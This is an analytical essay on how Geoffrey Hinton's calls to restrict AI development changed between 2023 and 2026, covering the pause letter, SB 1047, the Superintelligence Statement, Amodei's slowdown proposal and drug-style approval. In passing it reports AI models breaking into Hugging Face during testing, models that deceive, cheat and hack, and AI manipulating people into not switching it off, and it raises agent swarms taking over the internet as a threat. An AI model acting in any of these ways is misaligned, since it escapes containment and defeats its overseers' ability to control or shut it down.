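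"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", a 2023 paper Hinton co-wrote, calls for large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. That minimum is lower than the half Hinton had proposed on PBS.

They also wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt development and deployment if a system showed worrying abilities, until adequate protections were ready. Developers would have to show that the risks were acceptable. These proposals settle much of what Hinton's 2023 call left open, including who enforces a halt and who bears the burden of proof. But they let development continue until something alarming turns up, which reverses the call's default of waiting.

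In August 2024 he, Bengio, Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders in favour of SB 1047, a bill covering models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down completely, and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The state's attorney general could have sued violators. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing among other things that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

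### The Superintelligence Statement

Hinton did not sign the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, but he did sign its Superintelligence Statement, released on 22 October 2025. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until a broad scientific consensus holds that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports their doing so. Almost 65,000 people had signed by the time the institute published that month's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. They included eight Nobel laureates, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

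The Statement's condition is close to the one in Hinton's 2023 sentence, but stricter and clearer. The ban would stay in place if scientists concluded that nobody could control a superintelligence, while Hinton's sentence didn't say what should happen in that case. Under the Statement, the decision would also no longer belong to the developers. Scientists in general would have to agree, and even then the public could refuse.

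However, the ban covers much less than his 2023 call. Companies could keep training larger models as long as none was a superintelligence. Medical and scientific uses of AI, which he had said he would hate to see slowed down, could also continue.

The narrower target is harder to apply in practice than the pause letter's threshold, GPT-4, which already existed and which people could test. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and a company may not know beforehand which training run will produce one. Regulators would therefore have to stop companies before they reach it, and the signatories don't say at what point. They also don't say who would enforce the prohibition, though it would presumably be a law, or how anyone would recognise a scientific consensus. Hinton and LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for related work, disagree about whether machines would try to take over at all.

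Hinton seems never to have explained publicly why he signed the call to ban superintelligence but not the pause letter, though an argument he made in 2023 suggests a reason. He told PBS that rival countries would work together to prevent an AI takeover because none of them wanted one. A ban on superintelligence relies on that shared interest. The pause would have held back systems that governments and companies badly wanted and that few people expected to take over.

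It is less likely that he had become more hopeful about slowing AI down. Earlier in 2025 he told the podcaster Steven Bartlett, in an interview transcribed by Singju Post, that his main mission was now "to warn people how dangerous AI could be", and that he didn't expect development to slow because countries and companies were competing. That mission gave him a reason to sign a petition even if he expected it to fail, and in 2023 he had conceded that the pause letter was a way of getting attention.

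### What he backed in 2026

Egan reports in *Godfather of AI* that Hinton told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2026 that people could not keep control of superintelligent AI "in the simple way of just outthinking them". OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier. Hinton's alternative was to make AI systems benevolent while people are still in control, so that the systems care about people more than about themselves.

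This fits poorly with the Statement he had signed ten months earlier, whose signatories asked for both safety and control. A superintelligence that looked after people but made its own decisions might be safe without being controllable. Hinton could reply with his example of the baby that controls its mother, but the mother still makes most of the decisions.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to slow down and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet.

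He proposed that every leading company let outside evaluators work inside it with employee-like access, and he committed Anthropic to this at once. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where there were legal obstacles. He wanted democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones. But he wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training", and under his proposal companies would keep making stronger models but take longer over each.

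Two days later Hinton told ABC Radio in Australia that Amodei's warning was sensible. Wood (2026) reports in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* that Hinton also said nobody knows whether people can control systems more intelligent than they are, and that it would be foolish to build such systems until somebody does. This is the closest he has come to repeating the 2023 sentence, with the same condition and again no deadline. It also goes further than Amodei, who wanted time for safety work but did not make building superintelligence depend on its success. The difference from 2023 is again that Hinton would hold back systems that surpass people, rather than simply larger ones.

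Amodei also defended his own change of position with an argument that would help Hinton. He wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment (making AI do what people intend). He compared studying alignment then to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Current models, he argued, can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can learn a great deal from them in an extra year or two. Someone who accepted this could consistently reject the pause letter and back a slowdown three years later. The argument also fits Hinton's belief that developers learn about control by experimenting, but Hinton never gave it as his reason for not signing.

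On 16 September Hinton addressed a briefing on AI for US senators, according to Ma (2026) in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. Afterwards he said there was perhaps one year left to set limits, Fourlis (2026) reports in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. That week a Republican senator tried to rush through a bill that would let the government shut down dangerous AI systems, but another Republican blocked it. The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026) reports that Hinton told CNN a "kill switch" would not work in the long run. He had given the reason three years earlier, when he predicted that AI would learn to manipulate people into leaving it on, according to Hogg (2023) in *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’*.

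In a podcast on 6 October he backed a different idea, which he had heard at the Senate briefing. Under it, AI companies would have to convince a regulator that a product is safe before releasing it, as drug companies must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He said this costs around a billion dollars for a drug and that AI needed at least as much, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). In the same interview he said that AI would not stop and that people should not refuse to use it because of the risks, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). Hinton and his co-authors already wanted developers to bear the burden of proof in 2024, although Shibu (2026), in *He Helped Create Modern AI*, calls drug-style approval a new and bold idea.

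Approval before release would not have prevented the incidents that alarmed him that summer. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, before any regulator would have seen them. The comparison with drugs could extend to testing, since the FDA also has to clear a new drug before a company may try it on people, but Hinton spoke only of release.

A week later he signed an open letter that addresses the gap. He, Bengio and about 400 other scientists asked for an international body to set standards for containing AI models during testing and to record failures. According to Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, companies would report every failure to the body, and the public would eventually learn of them too. Kervin (2026) adds, in *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*, that models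 capable of hacking would have no internet access by default. The extent of the body's power is less clear. According to a Reuters story, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), it would enforce the standards, while Nichols mentions only setting them and tracking failures.

The Guardian published an interview with Hinton on the same day. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said that all of Hinton's predictions were wrong and that his estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity was "not grounded on science". *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Hinton's reply that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. Huang has a point about the number, and Hinton had partly conceded it on ABC Radio, saying only that the risk was well above 1 per cent and well below 99. But a risk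 that nobody can measure may still be large, and Huang offered no evidence that this one is small.

In November Hinton sounded gloomier about AI as a whole. "It might be that we would have been better off never developing it," he told the Guardian, as quoted in TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’*. He also thought governments might not regulate AI properly until after a serious incident. Later that month he spoke to Channel 4 News. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, puts him "definitely in the 'slow it down, fast' camp". That is Kennedy's description, but Hinton himself had asked whether it was better to join a careful company in the hope that it gets there first, or to "just try and slow everything down anyway".

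### Why scale has become a poorer measure

In 2023, objecting to larger models was more or less the same as objecting to more capable ones, because companies made much of their progress by scaling up. But better algorithms also make models more capable. A law with SB 1047's threshold would not cover a model that better algorithms made dangerous if it was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, much as Newsom had feared.

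Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, so a developer can get the same result with a sixth of the computing power. If a company had followed Hinton's call literally in May 2023 and never increased the computing power it used for training, then at that rate its models three years later would have matched ones that needed 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times as much computing power in 2023. The true figure would be lower, perhaps much lower, because some algorithms help only in very large training runs and researchers need computing power to discover new ones. A limit on scale would therefore still slow companies down, but it would not hold their models at a known level of ability.

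The size of a training run is also a poor measure of some of the dangers Hinton now talks about. The harm a swarm of agents can do depends partly on how many copies are running and what they can reach over the internet. Recursive self-improvement could make models more capable without making them larger. In the October podcast, Hinton described it as already under way and guessed that things would be far worse in a year or two.

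Legislators would need to limit something more directly tied to the danger. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws that would require testing and audits and set "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Such limits might also give a ban on superintelligence the stopping point it lacks. They would be harder to enforce than a limit on computing power, because inspectors would have to judge how much of a company's research its AI systems are doing instead of just counting chips.

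### Feasibility or target

The measures Hinton has supported differ widely in what they would restrict.

| Date | Measure | What it would restrict | Condition | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | The sentence | Further scaling up | Until developers understand whether they can control AI | Nobody named |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | Nothing | None | Nobody |
| May 2024 | Paper in Science | Exceptionally capable systems with worrying abilities | Until adequate protections are ready | Governments |
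| August 2024 | SB 1047 | Release of very large, costly models | If the risk of catastrophe is unreasonable | California's attorney general |
| October 2025 | Superintelligence Statement | Development of superintelligence | Until there is scientific consensus and public support | Nobody named, presumably governments |
| September 2026 | Amodei's slowdown | The rate at which capabilities improve | Time for safety work, which outsiders confirm | Companies at first, then governments |
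| October 2026 | Drug-style approval | Release of new products | Until the developer shows that they are safe | A regulator |
| October 2026 | Containment letter | Internet access for models that can hack | Off by default | An international body, with unclear powers |

Hinton's view on whether anyone can stop AI altogether has hardly changed. He said in May 2023 that stopping it was not going to happen, in November 2023 that it was far too late, and in October 2026 that AI would not stop. He has changed what he wants restricted, from larger models in general to superintelligence, unsafe releases and poorly contained tests. Each of these newer restrictions would leave most AI development alone, so he can support them while still predicting that AI will not stop.

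Hinton's view of a slowdown is harder to fit into this account. He had called a six-month pause "utterly unrealistic", and Amodei's plan depends on cooperation between the same competing companies and countries. Hinton told ABC Radio that the call was sensible, but he did not predict that a slowdown would happen. His remark about a serious incident suggests that he thinks governments could act if something frightened them enough, and by September OpenAI had already paused some of its work after a scare.

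A higher estimate of the danger does not explain the change, since he told Lazarus 50 per cent in 2023 and has used a figure of 10 to 20 per cent since. His estimate of the time left has shrunk much more. In 2023 he expected machines smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, and in autumn 2026 he was giving people one or two years to prepare.

He also seems readier to ask for things he may not get. In 2023 he said it was silly to sign petitions for a halt because people in China would not stop. Amodei still argues this way. In November 2026 he wrote that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. According to Kennedy, Hinton was not convinced that this was a good reason to press on. He can doubt it and still believe that China would not stop, because expecting a rival to continue does not by itself justify racing it.
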